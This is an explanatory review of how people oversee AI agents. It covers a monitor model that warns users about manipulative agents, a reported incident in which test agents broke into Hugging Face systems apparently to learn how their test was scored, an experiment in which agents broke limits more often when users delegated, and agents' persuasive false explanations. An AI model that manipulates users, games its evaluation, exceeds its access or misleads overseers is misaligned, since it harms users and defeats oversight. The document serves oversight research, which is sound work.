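A second language model can monitor an agent and warn the user about it. *LLM Wardens* (2026) tested such a monitor with 120 people, who made decisions while talking to an agent that was either honest or trying to manipulate them. The warnings lowered the manipulative agent's success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three scenarios. In a fourth, about hiring, the rate fell by 19 points, which was not statistically significant. The monitor also lowered the honest agents' success rate by an average of 8.6 points, partly because it presented some sound advice as possible manipulation.

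Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common manipulation is. The average benefit across the four scenarios is about 35 points. If following a manipulative agent does as much harm as rejecting an honest one, the sentinel is worth having only when more than about 20% of agents are manipulative:

8.6 / (8.6 + 35) ≈ 0.20

If following a manipulative agent does 20 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. Both figures assume that the attacker can't also mislead the sentinel, which is doubtful if the sentinel is a similar model reading the same text.

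### Agents that leave their task without an attacker

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

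The agents were not compromised as defined here, because no adversary had taken control of them. But an operator could see the same signs from a compromised agent, such as a command that the task doesn't need or a connection to an unfamiliar computer. In both cases, the right first response is to stop the agent and keep the records.

After an agent misbehaves, the operator's response should depend on the cause. If planted text redirected the agent, the operator needs to find that text and any other agents that read it. If the agent misbehaved without outside influence, every copy of the model might do the same, including copies that have never read anything from outside. Ruling out an intruder is therefore not enough reason to put the agent back to work.

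How people supervise an agent may affect how often it strays. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) strongly pushed agents built on two models to finish their work while a simulated user watched. It also told some of the agents to write down the basis for each decision.

| Simulated user | Runs in which the agent broke a limit | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves decisions to the agent** | 21 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
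| **Says nothing** | 9 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| **Agrees** | 7 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| **Asks questions** | 4 of 32 | 2 of 32 |

The difference between the silent user and the user who asked questions could be due to chance, but the difference between the user who delegated and the one who asked questions is too large for that. A pump works equally well whether or not its operator trusts it, but these agents were less trustworthy when the user expressed more trust. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real operators would ask questions or how long they would keep asking.

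### Which earlier findings carry over

Several findings from vehicles, aircraft and plants fit what researchers have seen with language models, although the evidence is thin.

| Earlier finding | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| **People check automation less as they come to trust it** | Usage data agree, but settings and the loss of dissatisfied users could explain part of the change |
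| **Operators need to learn the results in order to calibrate their trust** | Supported by the experiments with chatbots that argued for wrong answers |
| **A warning system's false alarms have a cost** | Supported for single conversations, but not for months of repeated alarms |
| **Busy operators think less about what might be wrong** | Not tested with a redirected agent |
| **An alert alone may not create suspicion** | Not tested with a redirected agent |
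| **Trust recovers only partly after an attack** | Not tested with a redirected agent |

The findings that have not been tested with language-model agents may not transfer well to them. An officer who saw a truck make an odd turn could compare its route with the commands sent from their own station. A language-model agent can answer questions about its odd behaviour, but its answer may be persuasive and false, which could end an operator's suspicion sooner than the evidence justifies.

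Researchers could adapt an existing experiment to test whether people can tell an attack on an agent from an ordinary fault. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent work through web pages designed to manipulate users, and skipped ahead when they disagreed with its actions. A similar experiment could add planted instructions to some of the pages and ordinary faults to others, with the same visible result. If the agent explained itself to only half of the participants, the experiment could also show whether its explanations make people more or less likely to notice the attack.
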